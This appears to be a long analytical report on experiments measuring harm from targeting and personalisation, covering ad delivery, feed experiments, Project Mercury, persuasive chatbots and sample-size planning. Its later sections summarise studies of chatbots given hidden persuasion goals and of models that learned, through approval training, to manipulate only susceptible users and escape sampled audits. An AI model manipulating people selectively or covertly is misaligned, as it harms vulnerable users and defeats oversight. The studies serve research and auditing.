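| Arm | Text that people see | Metadata | Women's share of impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | No phrase | 34.49% |
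| 2 | Ordinary | Phrase aimed at women | 36.56% |
| 3 | "Women applicants encouraged" | Phrase aimed at women | 35.86% |

An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. Arms 1 and 2 look identical to users, so any difference between them comes from the delivery system's response to the metadata. Arms 2 and 3 give the delivery system the same phrase, so the difference between them should come from the visible text. If Ȳ is the average outcome in an arm, then

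total effect = (Ȳ₂ − Ȳ₁) + (Ȳ₃ − Ȳ₂)

where the first bracket is the effect of delivery and the second the effect of the text.

The method makes three assumptions. The platform must assign users to arms at random. The arm must affect the outcome only through the text people see and how the system delivers it. Delivery in arm 2 must match delivery in arm 3. Pal and Susarla point out that an experimenter can check the third assumption by comparing the two audiences, though an advertiser can do so only for the traits that Meta reports.

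The delivery system's response raised women's share of impressions by an estimated 2.07 percentage points, and the visible text lowered it by an estimated 0.68. An ordinary two-arm test would have found only the net effect, a rise of 1.39 points.

None of these estimates is statistically significant. The standard errors are 1.84 points for the delivery effect and 2.12 for the text effect, so the data are compatible with a delivery effect anywhere from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of 5.7. The pilot lasted only seven days, and although each arm had more than 33,000 impressions, they were not independent. Delivery choices shift together over time, which made the standard errors about five times larger than they would be with independent impressions. In a parallel test with lower bids and about 1,600 impressions, both estimates changed sign, to −0.83 points for delivery and +4.08 for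 text, with standard errors of around 8 points.

The 0.68-point fall is also hard to interpret. The system chooses who gets an advertisement before that person reads it, so the visible text can change the audience only if early viewers' reactions influence the system's later choices. In that case, delivery in arm 3 differs from delivery in arm 2, and the third assumption fails. Pal and Susarla acknowledge that the text effect on delivery would be zero if the system had behaved identically in both arms.

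The design makes more sense for an outcome that the text could change directly, such as distress. The platform would have to survey everyone it assigned to each arm. If it surveyed only people who saw the advertisement, metadata that steered delivery towards already distressed people would appear to have caused their distress.

### Switching off personalisation

The largest experiment on whether personalisation itself exposes people to harmful material comes from India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform of about 200 million users, which she calls TipTop. In February 2023, TipTop replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users and kept another 6 million as a control group. The experiment ran until the end of the year.

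TipTop normally ranks posts using an embedding of each user's tastes. For treated users, it replaced this embedding with random numbers close to the average user's embedding, so their feeds no longer reflected what they had watched before.

Kalra analysed 231,814 of the 8 million, namely those who used the platform in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. She classified posts as toxic with Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for rudeness and abuse, and was particularly interested in posts attacking India's Muslim minority. In the first month, treated users differed from the control group in several ways:

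| Outcome | Change without personalisation |
|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| All posts viewed | −14% |
| Time on the platform | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | +18% |

Roughly half of the fall in exposure to toxic posts came from people using TipTop less, and the rest came from a less toxic mix of posts. Control users viewed about 19 toxic posts in the month. Treated users viewed 14 percent fewer posts overall, which would have reduced that number to about 16 if the mix had stayed the same. They actually viewed about 14 toxic posts.

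The average also hides opposite effects. Kalra divided users into fifths by how much of their earlier feed was toxic.

| Users | Toxic posts viewed, personalised feed | Toxic posts viewed, random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest earlier exposure | 10 | 13 |
| Highest earlier exposure | 38 | about 19 |

Random delivery showed people in the lowest fifth unwanted posts that personalisation had kept from them, but they didn't share more toxic posts as a result. People in the highest fifth shared 34 percent fewer toxic posts, but they also viewed 23 percent fewer posts overall.

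Kalra concludes that people's own tastes drive much of their sharing, because it fell by less than exposure did and treated users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. The fall in sharing is a straightforward experimental result, but the 18 percent rise in that proportion is harder to interpret because the number of toxic posts a person viewed was itself an outcome of the experiment. The treatment may have changed which toxic posts users saw and which users still saw any. Treated users searched more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.004 percent of shares, so searching can't explain much of the rise.

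Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 users. Treated users who had previously seen the most toxic material reported spending more time on other platforms, so some of their exposure may have moved there. Political attitudes didn't differ between the treated and control groups, and the survey was large enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points.

The experiment is good evidence that TipTop's personalisation increased average exposure to toxic posts. It doesn't measure how those posts affected users' wellbeing or the Muslims attacked in them. It also can't show what would happen if TipTop switched off personalisation for everyone, because only 1 percent of users were in the treated group, which gave people no reason to change what they posted.

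Random delivery isolates the effect of personalisation better than the chronological feeds that researchers tested with Meta in experiments published in 2023, because a chronological feed still depends on whom a user follows. Participants in Meta's experiments also had to opt in, as Kalra notes, whereas TipTop's users had consented only through its terms of service and didn't know they were taking part. This makes her sample more representative, but the lack of specific consent would be harder to defend in an experiment that might increase someone's distress.

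### Who controls the results

Kalra's agreement with TipTop did not restrict publication of her results, in part because she kept the company anonymous. A company that runs an experiment by itself can decide whether anyone else learns the result.

A lawsuit by US school districts accuses Meta of suppressing the results of a study it called Project Mercury. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked selected users to deactivate their Facebook accounts for a week, according to TechSpot. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

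The districts' filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. An unnamed Meta researcher allegedly disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". The filing also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relied on "cherry-picked quotes".

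The concern about media coverage has some basis. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But this is a better reason to improve the study, perhaps by adding outcomes that don't rely on self-reported feelings, than to stop studying the question.

Several of the lawsuits have since settled. In August 2026, a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. It also agreed to a hard cap on daily time limits for children and to end push notifications during weekday school hours. The same day, a federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states in her court, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

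More than 1,600 school districts have filed complaints against social media companies. Breathitt County in Kentucky, whose case was due to be tried first, settled in May 2026. Boninger (2026) says in *Taken for a Googley Ride* that the district's agreement with Google could become a template for hundreds of others. On 30 October, Meta also settled with the plaintiff in a Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. These settlements brought money and some product changes, but no verdict on whether Project Mercury's method was sound.

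Outsiders learned of the study about five years after it took place, and only because the lawsuit forced Meta to hand over documents. European rules now let approved researchers request the results of a platform's experiments, but researchers can't easily request results from an experiment they don't know about. Quotations from internal messages are also a poor substitute for the study itself. The underlying documents weren't public when Insurance Journal reported the allegations, and its article doesn't describe how Meta and Nielsen chose who would deactivate. If they didn't assign people at random, or if many people dropped out, the people who deactivated may have differed from the comparison group.

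Even a flawless version of Project Mercury would provide little evidence about the effects of targeting. Deactivating Facebook removes personalisation, but it also removes friends' posts, advertisements, notifications and the time people spend on them. If people felt better because they slept or went out more, a feed that showed everyone the same posts might have done just as much harm. To isolate the effect of personalisation, Meta would have needed another group that kept using Facebook without it. The results would still need careful interpretation, because people may use an unpersonalised feed much less, as TipTop's users did, and could feel better for that reason alone.

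## Independent experiments on feeds and persuasive chatbots

Researchers can run experiments without a platform's cooperation. They can change what volunteers see on their own computers, or build a chatbot and pay people to talk to it. They also decide what to measure and whether to publish, so a company can't shelve the results, as Meta allegedly did with Project Mercury.

### How a browser extension alters a feed

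A browser extension is a small program that people add to a browser such as Chrome. When a volunteer opens Facebook, the platform sends the page as usual, but the extension reads the posts before they appear and can hide, move or replace some of them. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers' extensions change the feed and which only record it.

Volunteers who notice the changes may behave differently. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, describes experiments at Columbia University with an extension that holds back each batch of posts until it has processed all of them. It leaves alone any advertisement already on the screen, so nothing vanishes while someone is looking at it.

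The extension hides content without the platform's knowledge, but the platform still records what volunteers click. When the Columbia extension replaced people's advertisements, the ads Facebook sent them became slightly less closely matched to them, perhaps because they were clicking on different things.

### Taking personalisation out of advertisements

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), Lam, Pandit and colleagues spent a week recording the advertisements that 244 paid participants saw in their browsers. They then paired the participants at random and, for a second week, showed each person the advertisements meant for their partner.

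Lam and colleagues paired participants and swapped their advertisements for a week. People's own advertisements did better than their partner's on every measure, including clicks, recognition and how interesting people found them. But the partner's advertisements did better after the week of exposure than before it, and Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent success of targeting may come from repetition. No group kept its own advertisements that week for comparison, so the improvement could have another cause, such as taking a similar survey twice.

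The first Columbia experiment was larger and had control groups. It included 1,825 US adults who used Facebook on a desktop computer. After six weeks of recording, the researchers randomly divided them into four groups.

| Group | What the extension did to Facebook's advertisements |
|---|---|
| Hide | Removed nearly all of them |
| Control for Hide | Nothing |
| Replace | Swapped them for advertisements aimed at other users |
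| Control for Replace | Swapped each one for itself |

Swapping an advertisement for itself controls for the side effects of replacement, which can slow a page down or change how it looks. Both replacement groups experienced these effects, so the difference between them comes from the loss of personalisation.

Clicks on the generic advertisements fell by 0.25 standard deviations in the first six weeks, and people spent 13 percent less time on Facebook over 19 weeks. Hiding the advertisements, by contrast, increased the number of posts and comments people viewed by 9 percent.

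The effects on time and viewing are less certain than those on clicks. They lose statistical significance when the analysis allows for correlation between the same person's days, which is the more cautious choice because the experiment randomised people, not days. The experiment also weakened targeting only moderately, raising the average distance between a user's demographic traits and an advertisement's usual audience by 11 percent.

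Neither intervention changed how much money people would want in return for giving up social media for four weeks. That amount measures how much they value the service, and someone can value a service that harms them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev points out that the analysis doesn't account for impulse buying or regret after a purchase. An auditor worried about betting advertisements would need to measure those outcomes.

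### Hiding toxic posts

The second Columbia experiment recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, and hid toxic text from half of them for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A machine-learning model estimated the share of readers who would find each post or comment toxic, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. This removed about 7 percent of what the treated group would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of what remained to roughly a quarter of the control group's level.

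Treated users became less engaged. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 percent, and they saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day across 38 other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter, although the extension did not alter what they wrote.

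People may have liked their feeds less without the toxic posts, or they may have disliked those posts but been unable to resist reading the replies. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people and varied how toxic the posts were. People shown the more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, although clicking earned them nothing.

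The researchers also asked how much participants would have to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. Participants seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones, although the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing without hate made no clear difference. Hateful posts may therefore raise clicks while making people worse off, and a platform that measured only clicks would count them as a success.

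### Moving hostile political posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization…* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues measured how posts changed people's feelings. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 US election campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile.

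After three days of recording, the researchers changed the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts at random places in the treated group's feeds. The researchers couldn't search all of X's posts, so they took the extra ones from other participants' feeds. Rearranging a feed took about three seconds when someone first opened it, and the control groups had the same delay.

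| Outcome (0 to 100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, though the confidence intervals for warmth almost reach zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare a warmth change of about 2 degrees to three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. The effects on anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief.

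The researchers measured anger with short surveys in the feed. They put each survey where a hostile post had been, or would have been, so treated and control users answered at comparable moments. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Exposure audits lack this kind of evidence, but an auditor can't estimate the effect of each post simply by dividing the total effect by the number of posts. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 percent in the first experiment and rose by only 23 percent in the second, yet the effects on warmth were about the same size. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance, but the first few hostile posts may also affect warmth more than later ones, or the added posts may have been unusually potent.

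Unlike the Columbia experiment, this one found no significant change in how long people used the platform or how often they shared posts. It lasted only a week and kept every post somewhere in the feed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

Researchers can also pay people to leave a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their self-reported wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Like Project Mercury, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of targeting.

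### Phones, volunteers and time

Browser extensions of this kind work on computers but not in phone apps. In the first Columbia experiment, participants did only about half of their Facebook browsing on a desktop, even though the researchers had looked for people who mainly used one. Hiding 86 percent of the advertisements on desktops removed only about 44 percent of those participants saw across all their devices. An extension would be of little use against the midnight app, because the notification arrives on the phone.

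The volunteers also differ from the people an auditor may worry about most. The Columbia advertising experiment and the X experiment enrolled only adults, and Piccardi and colleagues required that at least 5 percent of a participant's feed be about politics or social issues. A 15-year-old who watches dieting videos might not react as these people did.

Some effects take longer to appear than most experiments last. In the advertising experiment, the loss of personalisation had no significant effect on time spent during the first six weeks. The 13 percent fall appeared only in data covering a longer period.

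An extension also changes only the feed of the volunteer who installs it. If a platform hid toxic posts from all its users, each of them might write fewer toxic posts, which could lead others to write fewer still. The Columbia experiment gives some reason to expect this, but a trial with 742 scattered volunteers can't measure it.

### A persuasive message compared with none

Experiments on persuasive chatbots often address one of two questions that are easy to confuse. One is how much a message changes people compared with no message. The other is how much personalising the message adds. The total effect is the sum of two parts:

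personalised − none = (generic − none) + (personalised − generic)

Suppose a generic message moves opinion by 3 points and a personalised one moves it by 3.5. Personalisation then accounts for only half a point, and an auditor who attributed all 3.5 points to it would overstate its effect by a factor of seven.

The strongest recent evidence on the first question comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants held text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader and weren't told which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. People in the control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

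| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

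The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The fourth experiment measured what people did by letting them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

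When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

A change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful. For an auditor concerned with false beliefs, it is more worrying that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People were also almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the persuader's claims were false. To estimate the harm from false beliefs, an experiment would have to measure people's factual beliefs as well as their support for policies.

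Campaign advertisements are another useful comparison because a campaign may use a chatbot instead. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so an audit of one model may reveal little about another.

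### A personalised message compared with a generic one

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared personalised with generic messages in two experiments, one about immigration with 1,862 people and one about schools with 1,819. None of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made this comparison. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. Some people got a single generic message, and others got one tailored to their personal traits and beliefs. Two further groups had a conversation with the model.

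Most of the approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, so a bigger benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

The design isolates personalisation well because the same model wrote every message in the same setting. But the personalisation may have been mild. When Argyle and colleagues summarised each message's main argument in a sentence, the arguments in the tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. A system that knew someone's search history, or had talked to them every day for a year, might find an argument that it could not find using a short survey.

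Other trials of personalisation have had mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and later large experiments in which personalisation added little. The effect may also depend on the topic. In a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues, tailored and randomly chosen messages both changed opinions on a universal basic income, but only tailored ones clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy.

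Personalisation seems to matter more for clicks on advertisements, as the Columbia experiment found. This is consistent with the GPT-4 result because a generic advertisement may offer a product the user doesn't want, whereas both of GPT-4's messages argued for the same policy.

These trials also don't test how a targeting system chooses who gets a message, which is much of what it does. Everyone in Argyle and colleagues' treatment groups got one. If a betting company sends the same advertisement to everyone it selects, none of the harm comes from personalised wording, but a great deal may come from selecting people with a gambling problem. Testing this requires the comparison Imai and Li propose, between people the model selects and the same number selected at random.

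### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a topic they might never have raised. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that could try to persuade people only when an opportunity came up in conversation. They built a general-purpose assistant using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and recruited registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

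For eight weeks, one of the three groups had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against each user's view.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
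|---|---|---|
| Shift on a scale of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. The 1-point shift is not statistically significant, and the covert effect on the three-question scale is barely significant.

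The assistant had few opportunities to bring up a basic income and mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. By the end, 60 percent of the group had encountered it at least once.

The rarity of the intended argument explains only part of the difference. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points. If they affected only the people who heard the argument because of them, the effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

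Timing probably also contributed. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert group's shift was about three times as large as the overall estimate. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't causal, because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening.

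The same two models had larger effects in a separate survey experiment, where they changed opinions on a basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when people had to discuss it. An auditor who had only that result would greatly overestimate the effect of the hidden instructions in ordinary use. Measuring both how often the argument occurs and how much it changes opinions gives a more realistic estimate.

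The experiment might still understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade. Their participants had used the assistant for only a month and knew they were in a study. But the experiment might also overstate the effect, because participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week and the researchers chose a topic on which few people have firm views.

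Even with this restrained version, people in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also argue that outsiders can detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and looking for changes in its answers.

### Manipulative wording and actual influence

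An auditor needs no human participants to count how often a chatbot uses manipulative language. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such counts predict the chatbot's influence on people. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky fund. In one condition, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured the same choice instead of talking to a chatbot. They then measured whether people changed their minds and whether they would act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

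Telling the model to manipulate made it more influential on only some outcomes. In the policy studies, both versions of the chatbot influenced people more than the cards did, but neither version clearly outperformed the other. In the investment studies, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them or getting people to commit money. In the health studies, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version did.

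For the policy conversations, another language model counted eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. How often the persuading model used these cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Counting manipulative phrases, like auditing exposure, therefore does not measure harm.

The study's control group read one-sided cards, which limits what an auditor can conclude about the size of the chatbot's effect. The results measure how much a chatbot adds to biased reading, and its effect compared with no message could be larger. The funds and supplements were also fictitious, for good ethical reasons, so the choice of a riskier fund shows that the chatbot influenced participants, but not that anyone lost savings.

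Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on every outcome in all three subject areas, so a result from British volunteers may not hold in India, even for the same model and task.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A chatbot can also learn to target susceptible users without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. Even when only 2 percent of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

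A hypothetical example shows why training on approval can lead to this. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible and give a thumbs-up to 90 percent of manipulative answers and 60 percent of honest ones. The other users give a thumbs-up to 20 percent of manipulative answers and 70 percent of honest ones.

| How the chatbot behaves | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.8% |
| Manipulates everyone | 21.4% |
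| Manipulates only susceptible users | 70.4% |

The selective chatbot gets the most approval, so training pushes the model towards selective behaviour, provided that something in the conversation indicates which users are susceptible. The model only has to learn which answers win approval from which kinds of user. Like the click model that found people with gambling problems, it can do this without estimating its effect on anyone.

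This behaviour is hard to find by sampling. A random sample of 100 conversations would include an average of two with susceptible users, and there is about a 13 percent chance that it would include none. Checking a chatbot with standard prompts, as Velez and colleagues suggest, could also miss the behaviour unless some of the prompts sound like they come from a susceptible person. Simulated accounts like those auditors use on TikTok and X could supply such prompts.

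Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation by adding safety training or by using another model to filter out bad answers during training. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The experiments show that training on approval can produce selective manipulation, but because all the users were simulated, an auditor can't use the results to estimate how many real users are susceptible or how badly such a chatbot would hurt them.

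## How to plan an experiment that measures harm

Before anyone sees a result, the people planning a harm experiment should write down the harm outcome, the group at risk, the comparison condition and the smallest harm that would matter. Otherwise an analyst can look at sleep, mood and school grades and report whichever turned out best. For the midnight notification, the plan might say:

- The outcome is the share of users with a serious sleep problem after four weeks, meaning a score above a set cutoff on a sleep questionnaire.
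- The group is users aged 15 to 17 who have notifications switched on.
- The comparison is with four weeks in which the app sends these users nothing between midnight and 6 am, and doesn't deliver the messages later.
- The smallest harm that matters is a rise of half a percentage point, from 5.0 to 5.5 percent.

An increase of half a percentage point among a million teenagers means 5,000 more with a serious sleep problem. A regulator or an outside panel should set this figure, because a company has an interest in a larger one.

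### Three arms

The auditor then randomly divides users into three arms. In the "none" arm, nobody gets a midnight notification. In the "targeted" arm, the system chooses recipients as usual. In the "random" arm, the app sends the same number of notifications at the same times, but a lottery picks who gets them. The comparisons are

total harm = targeted − none

harm added by targeting = targeted − random

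Each term is the share of people in that arm, including those who got no notification, who have a serious sleep problem. Counting everyone also keeps divergent delivery from distorting the comparison.

Either difference can be zero while the other is large. Suppose two apps each notify half their users.

| | None | Random | Targeted | Total harm | Harm added by targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
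| First app | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0.5 points | 0 |
| Second app | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 0.5 points |

In the first app, a notification raises every recipient's risk by 1 point, so it makes no difference whom the system picks, and an auditor without a none arm would find nothing wrong. In the second app, half the users lie awake checking for replies. A notification lowers their risk by 4 points, because they can stop checking, and raises everyone else's by 2 points. Notifying users at random would therefore lower recipients' risk by 1 point on average. But the system picks two users who would have slept soundly for every one who was waiting for a reply, so its recipients' average risk doesn't change, and an auditor without a random arm would find nothing wrong.

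Li and Imai show that the difference between targeted and random treatment equals a covariance:

targeted − random = Cov(f(X), Y(1) − Y(0))

Here f(X) is 1 if the system picks a user and 0 if it doesn't. When the outcome measures harm, the covariance is positive if the system tends to pick people whom the notification hurts more than average.

The two arms must send the same number of notifications. When Meta replaced its click model with an uplift model, it also sent far fewer notifications, so a direct comparison of the two models would mix the effect of sending fewer notifications with the effect of choosing different people.

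Researchers have already run experiments with similar arms. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* analyses a Twitter experiment (2021) in which a randomly chosen control group never received algorithmic push notifications, though the experiment measured minutes spent on Twitter. The Columbia advertising experiment, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) describe in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, had one arm with almost no advertisements and another with the usual number but no targeting.

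For a single notification on a single night, a simpler trial may be enough. The app randomly decides whether to notify each user, and the analyst later works out whom the system would have picked. Li and Imai find that, under some simplifying assumptions, this design gives a more precise estimate of the gain from targeting than a trial with a separate targeted arm. It can also evaluate any number of targeting rules. Over four weeks, however, the system's choices depend on how users responded to earlier notifications, and the analyst cannot reconstruct those choices afterwards, so a live targeted arm is safer.

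### How many people the test needs

To compare two arms of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares with the harm outcome. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting the harm if it is real. For a rise from 5.0 to 5.5 percent, the formula gives about 31,200 people per arm.

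The difference in the denominator is squared, so halving the harm roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A test therefore needs far more people when the system reaches few of its users. Suppose notifications raise recipients' risk by half a percentage point, but the app sends them to only a tenth of the people in the targeted arm. The average rise across the arm is then 0.05 percentage points, and the test needs about 3 million people per arm.

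Low reach is common in practice. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign on a large Chinese short-video app. Between 1 and 5 am, the app boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Only 18.5 percent of the treated group received a clip, as did 2.3 percent of the control group. A test with this 16-point gap needs about 38 times as many people as one that reaches everyone in the treated group and no one in the control group.

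The campaign backfired, increasing late-night use by 14.75 percent across the treated group and by an estimated 93 percent among people who got a clip because of the campaign.

An auditor can avoid much of this dilution by letting the system choose whom to notify in the none arm too, recording its choices, and blocking the notifications. The analysis then compares only people the system picked at least once, starting from the first night it picked them. If the system picks a tenth of users, the auditor needs to enrol about 312,000 people per arm instead of 3 million. This works only for measuring total harm. Measuring what targeting adds still requires everyone's data, because the random and targeted arms notify different people.

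Two other choices can reduce the cost of the experiment. The targeted arm is the ordinary app, so if sleep is cheap to measure, the auditor can make that arm very large. The none arm then needs only about 15,000 people. The auditor could also measure minutes of sleep instead of counting serious problems. If sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of 75 minutes, detecting an average loss of 5 minutes takes about 3,500 people per arm. But an average loss of 5 minutes could mean a trivial loss for everyone or a serious one for a few, so the auditor should state in the plan which of these is the concern.

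### Testing whether harm is below a margin

Suppose a company runs a small test with 2,000 people per arm. Serious sleep problems affect 5.3 percent of users who get notifications and 5.0 percent of users who don't. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the company announces that notifications are safe. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.1 percentage points to a rise of 1.7, and a rise that large would be more than three times the smallest harm that matters. A test of this size would miss a true rise of half a point about nine times out of ten.

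A test can support a claim of safety only if it starts from the assumption that the harm is at least as large as a stated margin, and the data then rule that assumption out. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify uses such tests for guardrail metrics, which are outcomes that a product change must not worsen by more than a set amount.

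With a margin M, the hypotheses for a harm audit are

H₀: p₁ − p₀ ≥ M  against  H₁: p₁ − p₀ < M

At the 5 percent level, the notification passes if the upper end of the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference is below M. If M is half a percentage point and the notification is harmless, the experiment needs about 23,500 people per arm for 80 percent power. If the notification raises the rate by a quarter of a point, the experiment needs about 96,000 people per arm to show with the same power that the harm is below half a point.

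A notification can pass this test and still do harm. With a million people per arm and an observed rise of 0.1 percentage points, the auditor could be confident both that the notification causes sleep problems and that the rise is well below the margin. The report should give both findings, because a rise of that size means 1,000 more people with sleep problems in every million.

### Users who influence one another

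Teenagers who receive notifications may wake friends in the arm that receives none, which would hide some of the harm. Randomising by group, such as by school, addresses this by putting most friends in the same arm.

The price is a larger sample, because people in one group resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. The sample size has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people per group and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same group. With 50 users per school and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The test then needs about 61,800 people per arm, from more than 1,200 schools. Some influence will still leak between schools, because teenagers also have friends elsewhere.

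### Harms that build up slowly

Depression that follows a year of poor sleep may matter more than a month of poor sleep. The most reliable way to measure such a slow harm is a long holdout, in which the platform withholds notifications from one arm of the experiment for a year or more.

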